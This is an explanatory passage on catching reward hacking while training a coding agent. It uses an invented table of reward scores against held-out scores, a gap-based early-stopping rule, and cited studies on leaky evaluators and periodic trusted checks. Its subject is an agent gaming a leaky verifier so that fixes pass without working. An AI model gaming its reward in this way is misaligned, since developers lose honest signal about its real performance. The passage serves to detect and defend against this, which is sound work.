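The developer sets aside 1,000 bugs for a held-out measure and tests the agent on them every 100 steps. The reward's verifier scores each fix, and so does a stricter check that costs $2 per fix and never affects the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which a leaky evaluator supplies the reward for 500 steps of training and a strict one is used only for auditing. The table shows an invented run.

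| Training step | Fixes the reward accepts | Fixes the held-out check accepts | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 40% | −2 |
| 100 | 52% | 53% | −1 |
| 200 | 61% | 60% | 1 |
| 300 | 68% | 63% | 5 |
| 400 | 75% | 62% | 13 |
| 500 | 81% | 60% | 21 |
| 600 | 86% | 55% | 31 |

The developer stops training when, at two checks in a row, the gap has grown by more than 3 points since the previous check and the held-out score has not set a new record. At step 300 the gap has grown by 4 points, but the held-out score sets a new record, so training continues. Steps 400 and 500 meet both conditions, so the developer stops at step 500 and keeps the version from step 300, which fixes 63 percent of the bugs. Someone who watched only the reward would have continued to step 600 and kept a version that fixes 55 percent.

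Each condition makes up for a weakness in the other. The held-out score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Even if the true score were flat, three successive scores would fall in order by chance one time in six. The gap is more precise because both checks score the same fixes, and only the fixes on which they disagree add noise. If they disagree on 7 percent of fixes, the gap's margin of error is about 1.6 points. But the gap can widen while the agent is getting better, as it does at step 300.

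The rule uses changes in the gap and ignores its size. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias shifts the whole curve up or down but can't make it fall while the reward rises. Khalifa and colleagues note that passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking, so the developer can stop without knowing the cause of the gap but has to read the disputed fixes before repairing the reward. Computing the gap separately for large projects also helps, because a single average could hide a serious problem there. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found a worst gap of 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000.

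Stopping at the right time can matter more than improving the reward. In the science experiment by Yang and colleagues, randomly leaving out half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent. But the run with the full rubric had peaked at 67.5 percent before declining. That peak is the highest of about thirty noisy scores, so it is somewhat inflated, but noise is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference.

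The developer could instead use the trusted check as the reward for part of the training. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, some exploits would have stalled learning, but with a trusted check at every tenth step they only slowed it. Other exploits would have caused a collapse, and preventing that took a trusted check at every second step. Checking half of the million attempts at $2 per fix would cost $1 million, compared with $12,000 for the six held-out checks up to step 500.

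After stopping, the developer repairs the flaw that the disputed fixes reveal and trains again from the original model, as the experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest. In the meantime, the developer uses the version from step 300. If the repair draws on particular held-out bugs, the developer should replace those bugs before the next run, because the new reward reflects what they contain.
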